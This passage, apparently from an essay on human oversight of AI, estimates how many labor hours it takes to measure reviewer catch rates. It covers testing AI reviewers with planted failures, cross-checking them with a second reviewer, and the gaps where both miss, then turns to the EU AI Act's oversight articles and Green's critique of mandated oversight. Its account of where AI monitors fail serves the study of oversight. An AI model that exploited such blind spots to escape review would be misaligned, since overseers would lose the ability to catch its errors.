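A company can run such a test with little extra work by planting known errors in the queue. To measure a catch rate near 50% to within five percentage points, it needs about 384 planted errors, which take a little over three hours in total to review at 30 seconds each. If planted errors make up 1% of the queue, a team of 25 reviews that many in about 13 hours. Measuring one person's catch rate as precisely takes 40 eight-hour shifts. Planting more errors would speed this up, but reviewers tend to look harder when errors are frequent, so the measured rate could be higher than their rate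 in ordinary work.

Such tests could also replace Turan's assumed fatigue curve with a measured one. A company would only need to record how many items the reviewer had already checked when each planted error appeared.

### Who checks an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer can check agents without tiring, but people then have to check the reviewer instead. How many hours that takes depends on whether they already know what kind of failure to look for.

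People can write test cases for known kinds of failure. By the rule of three, an AI reviewer that catches 60 planted failures out of 60 probably misses fewer than 5% of failures like them. If a company writes 60 cases for each of 20 kinds of failure, and each case takes two hours, the tests take 2,400 hours. That is about 1% of the 219,000 hours a year needed to keep 25 human reviewers on duty around the clock. The company would need to replace the cases regularly, because developers who tune the AI reviewer on old cases will learn little from its score on them. Even if it replaced every case four times a year, it would still save most of the labor.

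Unknown kinds of failure take far more work to find. If a company's agents run a million sessions a day, ten of them bad, and an AI reviewer misses one of the ten, a person would have to read about three million randomly chosen approved sessions for a 95% chance of finding a miss. At ten minutes each, that takes 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years.

A second AI reviewer, preferably from another developer, can narrow the search. If a company runs a million sessions a day and the two reviewers disagree on one in 10,000, people have 100 disagreements a day to settle. At ten minutes each, that is about 17 hours of work, which a company running that many sessions can afford. Comparing the reviewers won't catch failures that both miss, so some people should still read approved sessions, concentrating on the ones that could do the most damage.

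### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law to require human oversight, but it sets almost no numerical requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

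Article 14 sets no minimum review time, maximum caseload or ratio of reviewers to systems. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. That rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

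Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but they remain free to organize their own resources. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, accept that a law covering so many uses can't prescribe a number of minutes, but argue that it could have required sufficient time for overseers.

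A regulator could perhaps reach the same result through the existing wording. An employer that gives one person 1,000 decisions a shift would struggle to argue that this person can oversee the system "effectively" or has the necessary support. But the regulator would have to prove each case separately, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to oversight requirements. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment to find out whether anyone would press it in time.

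Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. If the bias persists after training, as in the studies Green cites, awareness alone won't prevent it.

None of this applies yet. The AI Act's general application date was August 2, 2026, but legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* implementation timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. As of October, the standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management, and the others could still include guidance on staffing. A coding agent that works on a company's own software probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

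### Whether required oversight excuses bad systems

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Green argues that requiring oversight anyway does harm, because it reassures the public and gives agencies a reason to adopt systems they would otherwise have to defend. When something goes wrong, the frontline worker who approved the decision takes the blame, rather than the officials who bought the system and set the workload.

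One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the software is useless if it never changes a sentence, and needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion if it does.

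Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. A measured success rate for reviewers, which *READY or Not* calls for, would provide such evidence. The process would be slow for software that changes every few weeks, since each new version could change how well people oversee it.

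The main reply is that oversight provides accountability as well as catching errors. Corrêa and colleagues argue that a person or an organization can be held liable, compensate a victim or be deterred by the threat of punishment, while an AI system can't. A named reviewer with the competence and authority to change a decision gives the person affected someone who has to answer for it. For the same reason, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes recording the name of the person who gives each approval, though it concedes that its design can't ensure the person thought about it.

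This is a good answer when the reviewer has real control, like a doctor who reads an AI system's diagnosis and has time to disagree. It is much weaker for someone who signs off on a command every 30 seconds, or 960 in an eight-hour shift. Corrêa and colleagues themselves call appointed overseers the last and weakest link, and worry that the Act puts too much of the burden on them. A record that also named the manager who set the caseload would make someone answerable for how much time each decision got.
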